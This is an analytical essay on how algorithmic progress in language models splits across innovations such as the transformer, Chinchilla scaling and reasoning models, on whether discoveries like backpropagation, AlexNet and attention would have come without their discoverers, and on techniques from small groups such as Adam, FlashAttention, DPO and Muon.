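The extrapolation is the weakest point. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the fits start at about 10¹⁶ FLOPs, so the 2023 figures lie several orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. It ranged from 485x to 35,860x when they kept the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and from 17x to 2,160,000x when they changed the exponents without holding any measured loss fixed.

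The total is therefore very uncertain, but the share that comes from the two scale-dependent changes is much less so. If everything else still contributes 2.6x, those two changes make up about 85% of the logarithmic total at 485x and 91% at 35,860x.

Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap between it and the transformer. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 word pieces, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may have a larger advantage on long texts.

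Mixture-of-experts may also belong with the scale-dependent changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOPs and another that found 20x at 10²⁰. Both found that the gain grows with compute, but their figures conflict because the larger gain is at the smaller scale. If the reconstruction used 7x for mixture-of-experts instead of 2x, the total would rise to about 11,800x, the transformer's share would fall to about 63%, and three innovations would account for nearly all of the total.

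The 22,000x estimate is 6.5 times the reconstructed 3,360x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from data selection, better ways of splitting text into tokens, an error in the exponents, or a long tail of innovations they did not include. If the whole gap came from small improvements, the transformer would still account for 59% of the total gain on a log scale, and the two scale-dependent changes together for 72%.

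There is some evidence for the long tail. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) examines a public contest to train a model about the size of GPT-2 Small (2019) to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The data are also fixed, so entrants can gain only by improving the design and the training procedure. Efficiency improved about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 30x in total relative to GPT-2-era training, and most records beat the previous one by a modest factor. At that rate, efficiency would have improved 6.8x from 2019 to 2023, while the ablations and scaling experiments predict 2.85x. Some contest tricks probably work only at one model size, but Gundlach also thinks the experiments likely missed some innovations.

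The contest is the best evidence here that many small gains can add up. But a 30x gain over seven years is much less than the gain from the transformer at large scale.

The choice of starting point also matters, and the transformer looks decisive because the comparison starts just before it. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but stays a constant 2x more efficient than an ordinary transformer. If the same reconstruction starts from an early transformer, the remaining gain is only about 9.6x (3.7 × 2.6), and Chinchilla scaling accounts for 58% of it on a log scale.

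Similarly, in image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on a standard test halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, so the measured rate of progress was more than ten times as fast for the higher target.

### Doubts about the 22,000x

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that Ho and colleagues' 22,000x estimate treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. In practice, some methods are better than others, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

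This could bias the estimate in either direction. If developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the equation attributes gains from the methods to the data and understates progress. If good methods let a developer use less data, the equation overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the estimate for a true rate of 45% a year was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

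Ho and colleagues may have overestimated the rate of progress. They estimated the exponent that links loss to the amount of data at about 0.04, while controlled experiments found about 0.37. The rate is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data.

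The full correction looks too large. Cutting the growth rate to a ninth would turn 22,000x into about 3x over the same period, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9x directly, even on tiny models. Still, the criticism makes it hard to treat 22,000x as an established total that any list of innovations has to account for.

Ho has since conceded much of this. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, he called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The error bars on the estimates he collected ran from about 1.1x to 300x a year. His own best guess, which also counts training after pretraining, was about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x.

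Ho doubts that a constant supply of new algorithms could produce gains of 10x a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, although the two do not look very different on paper. He thinks scale dependence explains part of the measured rate and better training data, covered in its own section below, explains much of the rest. He is wary of relying on one paper, especially one that extrapolates so far, and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on growing compute cannot explain this improvement.

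Other estimates of the overall rate of progress don't show how much of it comes from a few innovations. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5x a year, in line with Ho and colleagues, but either hundreds of small ideas or one large one could produce that rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses test scores instead of loss, and its data include too few models to check whether gains grow with scale.

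### Is the transformer one idea?

The reconstruction lists the transformer in a single row, which makes progress look more concentrated than it might if the transformer's parts had separate rows. The 2017 design combined several existing techniques. Translation researchers had been using attention, the mechanism that compares words with one another, since 2014. The shortcuts between layers came from the ResNet, and an early form of normalization dated from 2016.

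If seven such ingredients contributed equally, each would have a gain of about 2.3x (352 to the power of one seventh), not far above the 1.87x for moving the normalization step. The same history would then look like a series of moderate improvements, and the transformer would just be the point at which somebody combined them.

But nobody has shown that each ingredient alone produces a gain close to that size. Gundlach and colleagues compared whole designs, so their experiments do not show which part made the slope steeper. The extra efficiency might come almost entirely from dropping the LSTM's word-by-word memory, or it might require the full combination.

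When components depend on each other, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose that component A gives a 2x gain alone, component B gives no gain alone, and the two together give 8x. If A is added first, it gets credit for 2x and B for 4x. If B is added first, it gets no credit and A gets the full 8x. One solution, the Shapley value, averages each component's credit over every possible order. Averaging the logarithms of the gains gives A 4x and B 2x. This division is fair in a mathematical sense, but it doesn't mean that either component would have produced its share without the other.

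Chinchilla scaling can count as a discovery or as the correction of a mistake, since later work traced the 2020 advice on dividing compute between model size and training data partly to the small size of the models behind it. If developers had divided their compute correctly from the start, they would have got the extra 3.7x as soon as their models were large enough. If Chinchilla counts as a correction, its gain is credited to the transformer, whose share becomes 88%.

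Some of the credit also belongs to growth in compute. The 352x depends on a 2023 compute budget that nobody would have spent on a language model in 2017. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 21,400x at a larger budget. Forethought notes that holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOPs would have reduced that total to 155x, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. So the transformer became more valuable each year partly because companies bought more chips, which its inventors had little to do with.

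Whether to count the transformer as one innovation or several depends on the purpose of the count. A laboratory deciding whether to invest heavily in a new architecture should count it as one, because the laboratory would adopt the whole design. Someone who wants to know how many separate insights progress required should count the transformer's ingredients individually, and will find progress much less concentrated. The ablations support the narrower claim that most later changes to the transformer's design made little difference to pretraining efficiency.

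### Reasoning models

All of these estimates concern pretraining, and the reconstruction includes no innovations after 2023. The most important change since then was probably in the training that follows pretraining. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

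Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1's test scores. The estimate was based on how scores related to pretraining compute in OpenAI's earlier models, and it came to about 9x on a set of graduate-level science questions. For Anthropic's Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. Training the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute than training the models they came from.

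In the Claude comparison, the training and the extra thinking time contributed about equally to the gain, but the extra thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text for each answer. The estimate also relies on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. It leaves out other improvements between the models in each series, which could make the true gain larger.

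Epoch AI suggested that the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's. It is larger than the 7.2x that Ho and colleagues estimated for the transformer, but not the 77x or 352x from the scaling experiments. The comparison is loose because one set of figures is based on test scores and the other on loss.

Pretraining efficiency misses much of the progress since 2024, mainly because it is measured by loss rather than test scores. Reasoning training makes a model better at solving problems but not at predicting the next word of ordinary text, so it does not show up in the loss. The same is true of training models to follow instructions and connecting them to tools. Methods that let models handle long documents were also important, although *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives no figure for their value.

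Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, frontier models improved by about 8 points a year on a combined index of test results before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures, all three of which concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. The fourth measure gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task.

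The timing suggests that one idea made a large difference, though companies also spent much more on reinforcement learning over the same period. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge argues that reinforcement learning with checkable answers is the main algorithmic improvement of recent years to have had a massive impact, but he credits better data with more of the progress overall.

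Reinforcement learning may be another scale-dependent innovation. A small model solves so few problems that it earns too few rewards to learn from. Forethought thinks the method probably works much better on large models, but acknowledges that the evidence is not conclusive. Testing this would take a scaling experiment like the one Gundlach and colleagues ran on transformers and LSTMs. Outsiders can't test it by comparing existing models, because developers publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining.

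## Whether breakthroughs would have come without their discoverers

Even if the transformer accounts for most of the measured gain in pretraining efficiency, its eight inventors may not have caused most of that progress. If another group would have published a similar design a year later, the inventors' counterfactual contribution is the difference that year made. Nobody can rerun history without them, so researchers look for multiple discoveries, in which people reach the same result independently at about the same time. Each discoverer in such a case was replaceable, because somebody else also found the result.

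### Merton's argument

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the same office.

Robert Merton thought it was normal for several people to make the same discovery independently. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once are the cases "requiring special explanation". He thought that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on a problem, somebody will solve it. A discovery may look unique only because other researchers gave up when they read the announcement.

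Merton qualified this argument in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed, so they can't say how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely. He also argued that a genius's discoveries would all have been made eventually, but by many different people, so one genius does the work of many lesser scientists. On this view, researchers can differ greatly in ability even if none of them is irreplaceable.

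A long list of simultaneous discoveries doesn't prove that discoveries are inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, as Bikard (2013) recounts in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*. On average, 368 apples go to one man each, 264 go to two or more, and 368 stay on the tree. About 63% of the men reach for the same apple as someone else, by chance alone. The psychologist Dean Simonton concluded that the apples left on the tree matter too, because discovery is not inevitable if some discoveries never happen.

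### How often it happens

To measure how often separate teams make the same discovery, researchers need a collection that also includes discoveries made by only one team. Structural biology comes closest to having one. Scientists who work out a protein's shape deposit it in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until around the time their paper appears. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) looked for structures that a second team had deposited before the first team's version became public. They found 1,611 such cases, involving about 5% of the 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017.

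That figure is low if multiple independent discovery is the norm, but it counts only near-ties. A structure usually stays hidden for two to six months, so the figure leaves out a team that was a year behind. Papers that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners, while scientists in a survey predicted 59% fewer. Reputation also affected how the citations were divided. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the pair's citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got 46%.

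Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews this and other evidence and estimates that independent discovery occurs for about 2–3% of papers. If someone drops an idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). On those figures, nobody else would have published most papers within 20 years, though mainly because few other people would have bothered to write them.

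Important problems attract more people. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after 20 years falls to 12%. He therefore thinks a field's main results are fairly sure to be found by someone, while its details depend largely on chance. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are more likely to be missed, because few people are looking for them.

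Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. In 105 cases, more than one person had made a serious attempt or described a workable mechanism, and in 72 cases (38%) more than one had succeeded or come close. These counts may be too high, because the list consists of famous inventions and historians search hardest for forerunners of those. The count of 105 also includes Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a transistor that nobody could have built with the materials of the time.

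### What counts as the same discovery

The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in 1966 that Ogburn and Thomas had lumped different inventions together under one name. Several people had invented electric telegraphs, for example, but their telegraphs were different. Another economist, Don Patinkin, wanted to count people as co-discoverers only if the idea was central to their own work. Depending on how strictly a shared discovery is defined, almost all discoverers or almost none count as replaceable.

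Bikard tried to let scientists decide which papers reported the same discovery. When they regard two papers as the same discovery, they tend to cite both in the same bracket, so that each gets credit. Starting with 42,106 articles in 15 leading journals, Bikard looked for pairs of cited papers that had no author in common and had appeared within a calendar year of each other. At least half of the articles that cited either paper had to cite both, and a program then checked whether the two citations were side by side. This produced 578 discoveries by 1,246 teams. A later version of the dataset has 10,927 pairs, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

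Those pairs make up less than 0.1% of the 29.3 million papers in the database Bikard searched, but the method can find only pairs that other papers cite often enough to analyse. It is therefore a poor way to estimate how many twins there are, though it is good for studying what happens to them.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reached a much stronger conclusion, that breakthroughs come in multiples "rather than as singular events". They studied 12,564 journal papers with at least 100 citations and a high disruption index, and treated papers with the same most-cited reference as the same discovery. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for example, both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper and proved in the 1930s that no procedure can settle every question in logic.

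That example is a good one, but the rule behind it is loose, since two papers can improve on the same predecessor in different ways. In support of the rule, Li and colleagues report that a disruptive paper and its most-cited reference had the same field label 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance. This is evidence that the papers were about similar topics, but papers on similar topics can make different discoveries. Li and colleagues also treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's account of DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data. Their study leaves out conference papers, so it provides little evidence about machine learning, where AlexNet, the ResNet and the transformer all appeared at conferences.

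Its finding that some problems attract far more co-discoverers than chance would produce is probably more robust. In Price's orchard, the number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups almost never occur. Li and colleagues found a long tail instead, both in their own data and in three other collections, as we would expect from Clancy's argument about important problems.

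In another 2025 study, researchers trained a neural network to give each paper a position based on the citation record, then looked for pairs with nearly the same pattern of later citations. They had noticed that the disruption index can give conflicting scores to two papers that report the same discovery. R&D World reports that 64 of 80 candidates among highly cited physics papers were simultaneous discoveries. That is a good success rate for a search tool, but it doesn't measure how many discoveries were not made simultaneously by others. The method also can't find simultaneous discoveries in communities that never cite each other.

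### Backpropagation

Deep learning is a better test of these ideas than a database, because we can ask who else was close and what they had shown. Backpropagation makes it practical to train networks with many layers. It starts from the error in the network's output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how much each adjustable number contributed to that error.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method for calculating derivatives that underlies backpropagation in 1970, but did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed a similar method in a 1974 thesis and applied it to neural networks in a 1982 paper. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the famous account in *Nature* in 1986, showing that a network's inner layers could learn useful features of the data.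 Hinton has said that press reports crediting him with inventing backpropagation are wrong.

Backpropagation is a clear example of what Merton called a multiple, a discovery that several people make independently. The 1985 and 1986 versions appeared a year or less apart, but the early versions had little effect on the field. Merton argued that a discovery has to be noticed as well as made, and that its chances of being noticed improve when several people make it. The 1986 paper mattered largely because it persuaded people, and it is harder to say who else would have done that than who else would have found the algorithm.

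### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. The team trained it on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many calculations in parallel.

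None of those ingredients was new. Microsoft researchers had trained a convolutional network on a GPU in 2006, speeding it up about three to four times. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, trained much faster GPU networks, one of which beat human performance in a traffic sign recognition contest. Schmidhuber has often pointed out that the Lugano networks won several image contests before AlexNet.

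The Lugano group had shown that deep convolutional networks on GPUs could win on small images of characters and signs. AlexNet then won by a huge margin on 1.2 million varied photographs, a problem that most of computer vision cared about. Cireșan was first by a year if the breakthrough is defined loosely. Under a strict definition, nobody else made it independently at about the same time, but someone would very likely have tried the same thing on ImageNet within a year or two, since the data was public and the chips were on sale.

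The 2013 ImageNet contest, which deep networks dominated, doesn't show whether the breakthrough would have come without AlexNet's creators, because by then everybody had seen AlexNet. Potter's essay describes a similar case, in which Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanizing rubber in England, but apparently only after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Rivals likewise reproduced OpenAI's o1 within months, but they already knew it could be done.

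### Residual and highway networks

In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published highway networks, which carry the signal past each layer along a shortcut. If *x* is what enters a layer and *H*(*x*) is what the layer calculates, the output is

$$y = H(x)\,T(x) + x\,C(x)$$

where *T* and *C* are gates, numbers that the network learns to set between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The Lugano group borrowed the gates from the LSTM, and usually set *C* to 1 − *T*. In December 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia published the ResNet, in which

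$$y = H(x) + x$$

The ResNet is a highway network with both gates fixed open, as Schmidhuber often says. Highway networks had made it possible to train networks of 100 layers or more, but had not shown that the extra depth improved accuracy. The ResNet showed that it did, and an ensemble of ResNets up to 152 layers deep won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error of 3.57%.

Kaiming He and colleagues, who introduced the ResNet, described highway networks as concurrent work. The highway networks paper came out seven months before theirs but became less famous. Without the ResNet, somebody would very likely have tried removing the gates from highway networks before long, since simplifying a working design is a routine experiment. The ResNet paper, the most cited of this century, may therefore have brought its result forward by only months.

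### Attention and the transformer

Early neural translation systems read a sentence with one recurrent network (a network, like the LSTM, that processes words in order) and squeezed its meaning into a single list of numbers, from which a second network wrote the translation. Long sentences suffered. In September 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the second network look back at every word of the original. For each word it writes, the network gives each original word *j* a relevance score *e*, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the words' representations *h*:

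$$a_j = \frac{e^{e_j}}{\sum_k e^{e_k}}, \qquad c = \sum_j a_j h_j$$

As a practical tool, attention would probably have arrived within months without Bahdanau, because others were close to it. Alex Graves had used a similar weighted average to generate handwriting in 2013, and in October 2014 researchers at DeepMind and Facebook separately published networks that searched a memory in much the same way. Schmidhuber claims that the idea dates from 1991, when he described a network that stored associations in the fast-changing weights of another. In 2021 his group proved that a simplified form of the transformer's attention is mathematically equivalent to this. But the 1991 work was tested only on small artificial problems and had little influence on translation research.

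The transformer is harder to call. Its inventors dropped the recurrent network and kept the attention, so that the calculations could run in parallel. Other researchers had already used attention within a single text, inside recurrent models, in 2016. In May 2017, five weeks before the transformer paper, a group at Facebook published a translation system that replaced recurrence with convolutions and kept attention between the two languages. On a standard English–German test it scored 25.2, the transformer 28.4, and Google's earlier recurrent system 24.6. (The score, called BLEU, measures overlap with human translations.)

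So at least one strong rival was also trying to get rid of recurrence, for the same reason, and had gone part of the way. The remaining step was to remove the convolutions. Llion Jones, one of the inventors, has made that step sound partly accidental. At an event NVIDIA reported on, he recalled that the team had begun removing parts of the model to measure the damage, and was surprised when its performance improved. According to a note in the paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention, and Noam Shazeer proposed the form of attention they used.

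Other researchers might have run the same experiment, but there is no good evidence that anyone outside Google was about to. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, a proposal for a tutorial, tries to make the design look obvious by building it up from simple word-counting models, and calls the attention formula the trickiest step. It also uses dynamic convolutions, from 2019, and the MLP-Mixer, from 2021, which both came after the transformer, so the route is easier to see now than in 2017. A reasonable guess is that an equivalent design would have appeared one or two years later.

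### The value of a year

These researchers brought results forward, by months for attention and residual connections and perhaps by a year or two for the transformer. It seems that none of these discoveries would have taken decades without them. The value of having the results sooner depends on what later researchers built on them.

Suppose a field produces one important result a year, and each adds 10 units of benefit a year from the moment it arrives. Over ten years the total is 10 + 20 + … + 100 = 550. Without the discoverer of the first result, a rival would have found it a year later. If every later result depends on the one before and would also have been delayed by a year, the total without the discoverer is 0 + 10 + … + 90 = 450, so the discoverer added 100 units. If the later results don't depend on the first, only the first is delayed, and the discoverer added 10.

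Most real cases probably fall in between, because later results also wait for other things, such as faster chips. If half of the remaining delay disappears at each step, the second result arrives six months late, the third three months late, and so on, and the loss is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or about 20. More generally, if each result passes on a fraction *r* of its delay to the next, the loss over a long chain is

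$$\frac{10}{1-r}$$

Crediting the discoverer with the first result and everything built on it gives 550. That figure is right only if nobody else would have found the result within the ten years and none of the later work could have happened without it.

For the transformer, *r* was probably well below 1. OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT, both from 2018, used the transformer and might have come later without it. But other researchers showed early in 2018 that pretraining worked with LSTMs, so that idea didn't depend on the transformer. The larger models that followed needed money and chips, and chips kept improving independently of these inventions. But the money came partly because transformers kept getting better as they grew, so a delay in inventing the transformer would have carried over into later years.

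A head start could matter much more at an earlier stage, when a subject is unfashionable. In the early 2000s most computer-vision researchers used hand-designed features, and only a few groups, including those of Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Schmidhuber, kept working on deep neural networks. Clancy considers this kind of situation fragile, where few people are trying an idea that turns out to matter. The decision to keep working on neural networks may have been harder to replace than any of the famous papers, although faster chips and larger datasets would eventually have made the idea attractive.

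### Whether another design could have won

If the transformer had been found later, the field might have settled on another architecture first, and the transformer would then have had to displace an established rival.

Scientific communities start to work on different topics when they lose contact. Clancy describes a study which found that during the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the topics of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans had barely studied. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on that kind of problem. Yet it isn't clear that the collapse of the Soviet Union made much difference to the overall quality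 of mathematics, so the two traditions may have been about equally productive while working on different subjects.

Another architecture could have taken the transformer's place. In 2019 Facebook researchers built a convolutional model that at least matched the transformer at translation. At the NVIDIA event, Shazeer compared recurrent networks to the steam engine, saying the industrial revolution could have run on steam but it would have been "a pain". If the scaling experiments are right, though, recurrent networks would have struggled to keep up with the transformer.

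Hardware favoured the transformer, because GPUs work best with designs that do many calculations at once. Engineers have since tuned chips and software to transformers, so a new design has to compete with years of tuning as well as the original idea. Aidan Gomez, another inventor of the transformer, told the same audience that the world needs something better. State-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network that can process a sequence in parallel during training, have come close to matching transformers at moderate sizes. Many developers who use them in large models still include some attention layers, which suggests that attention is used for more than historical reasons.

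If "Attention Is All You Need" had never appeared in 2017, the most likely replacement would have been another design that used attention and ran well on parallel chips. Its details could easily have been different. For example, it might have used convolutions, which the transformer does not. Nobody knows whether it would have scaled as well.

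## Techniques from individuals and small groups outside the major labs

The transformer came from Google, but several techniques in today's leading models came from people without access to a large company's computers. If this happens often, useful ideas come from a much larger group of people than the staff of the frontier labs. Five cases are especially well known.

| Technique | Published | Authors | Report of a large model that used it |
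|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | December 2014 | 2, at the Universities of Amsterdam and Toronto | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) |
| Rotary position embeddings | April 2021 | 6, at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen | PaLM (Google, 2022) |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 5, at Stanford and the University at Buffalo | LLaMA (Meta, 2023) |
| Direct preference optimization | May 2023 | 6, at Stanford | Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) |
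| Muon | October 2024 | 7 on the write-up, including 2 from MIT | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) |

The last four each took between nine and fourteen months to get from publication to a large company's model.

### How the first four work

Adam is an optimizer. For each parameter, the gradient *g* shows which way to move to reduce the error, and how steeply the error changes. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, both doctoral students, proposed keeping a running average *m* of the gradient and another, *v*, of its square. Each step is then

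$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where η sets the step size and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the gradient holds steady, *m* and √*v* have the same size, so the parameter moves by about η whether the gradient is 0.001 or 100. If the gradient keeps changing sign, *m* stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves. Kingma and Ba combined two earlier methods and tested the result on small problems, such as recognising handwritten digits. Most large models later used AdamW, a 2017 modification by two researchers at the University of Freiburg.

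Rotary embeddings give a transformer information about word order, which attention on its own ignores. Jianlin Su's method groups the numbers that represent a word into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the word's position. A word at position *a* turns by *a*θ and one at position *b* by *b*θ, so their positions affect the score that compares them only through the difference, (*a* − *b*)θ. Two words five places apart therefore relate in the same way at the start of a document and at the end. Su first described the idea in Chinese on a personal blog. EleutherAI, an online collective of volunteers, explained it in English and trained an open model with it in 2021.

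FlashAttention changes how a GPU calculates attention without changing the result. Attention on a passage of 8,000 words produces a table of 64 million scores, and moving that table in and out of the chip's large, slow memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Tri Dao, a doctoral student at Stanford, and four colleagues split the work into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory, and never stored the whole table. On a machine with eight GPUs, they trained one well-known model 15% faster than the industry record. Meta's LLaMA report credits the Stanford work and a 2021 paper by two Google researchers as the inspiration for its own attention code.

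Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model to favour the answers people prefer. Developers used to do this in two stages: they trained a second model to predict people's ratings, then used reinforcement learning to push the first model towards higher ones. The Stanford team showed that the ideal result of those two stages has a known mathematical form, so a developer can skip both and minimise

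$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model made before this training, *y*ᵥᵥ is the answer people preferred and *y*ₗ is the one they rejected. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy. The loss falls as, relative to the copy, the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

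The largest model in the Stanford team's DPO experiments had 6 billion parameters and came from EleutherAI. The team was outside the major labs, but much of its data on people's preferences came from public releases by OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta later compared DPO with reinforcement learning for Llama 3 and found that DPO took less compute and gave better results.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

Muon came out of a public contest that Gundlach used as evidence for a long tail of small improvements. In May 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had code that trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small in 45 minutes on eight GPUs. Keller Jordan, who did not work at a frontier lab, started keeping a list of increasingly fast versions. According to the project's page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants may change nearly everything except the data and the target loss, but must repeat their runs enough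 times to rule out luck.

Each speedrun record has a date, the code, and the names of the people responsible, so the list is an unusually complete public account of who contributed what. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the time had fallen to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. At the GPU price that Gundlach uses, about $3.44 an hour, the cost of a full run fell from about $21 to about 66 cents. In June, Wang (2026) reported a time of 77.34 seconds from a project that uses AI to do AI research.

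Jordan introduced Muon in the third record, with Jeremy Bernstein of MIT. Adam treats every parameter separately, while Muon handles a whole matrix of them at once. The gradients for a matrix can be broken down into directions, each with its own strength, and Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal so that the weak directions also count. An exact calculation would be too slow. Muon instead runs five passes of a formula that needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. Each pass turns a strength *s* into

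$$3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A strength of 0.01 ends at 0.70, so the initial tenfold gap almost disappears.

Muon's formula is a variant of one that Günther Schulz published in 1933. Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested it as a faster way to run Shampoo, an optimizer that Google researchers proposed in 2018, and Bernstein sent Jordan the draft. Jordan had already worked out many of the practical choices in an earlier contest to train quickly on small images. *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that Muon uses data about 1.5 times as efficiently, with less than 2% extra running time.

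### How skewed the gains are

Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, or 21%, which is only the fifth-largest cut on the list. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, class Muon among the contest's deep contributions and compare it with changes that other people had already invented. A bundle of known techniques cut the time by 32%. Switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool in the programming library PyTorch, cut it by 30%, and upgrading PyTorch cut it by 8%. Earlier, in the second record, tuning the learning rate and adding Su's rotary embeddings had cut it by 30%.

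METR sorted all 77 records by where the idea came from. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere gave a 6.7x speedup, ideas adapted from existing work gave 3.0x, and ideas invented in the contest gave 1.6x. On a logarithmic scale, the inventions made up about 14% of the total speedup, and Muon's first version was about half of that. Two of the next three records improved Muon or spread its work across the GPUs, and with those included, Muon accounts for about 14% of the total.

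The gains are concentrated in a few records and a few contributors. The five largest of the 76 records that improved on the starting point make up about 47% of the total speedup on a log scale. In July, METR (2026) found that the top 10 of the 38 contributors at that time accounted for 90% of the speedup, compared with the roughly 51% expected under a Pareto distribution with α = 2.

But I would be wary of reading ability into this, and so should anyone who looks at the order of events.

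If the gain from each of the first 41 records is split equally among the people named on it, Jordan gets about 41% of the total, Braden Koszarsky about 16%, and a pseudonymous contributor called Grad62304977 about 13%. Larry Dial, who set nine of those records, gets less than 5%. The first three joined when a published technique could still take minutes off the time, while Dial joined after most such techniques were already in use. About three quarters of Jordan's share comes from tuning, software upgrades and borrowed techniques rather than from Muon.

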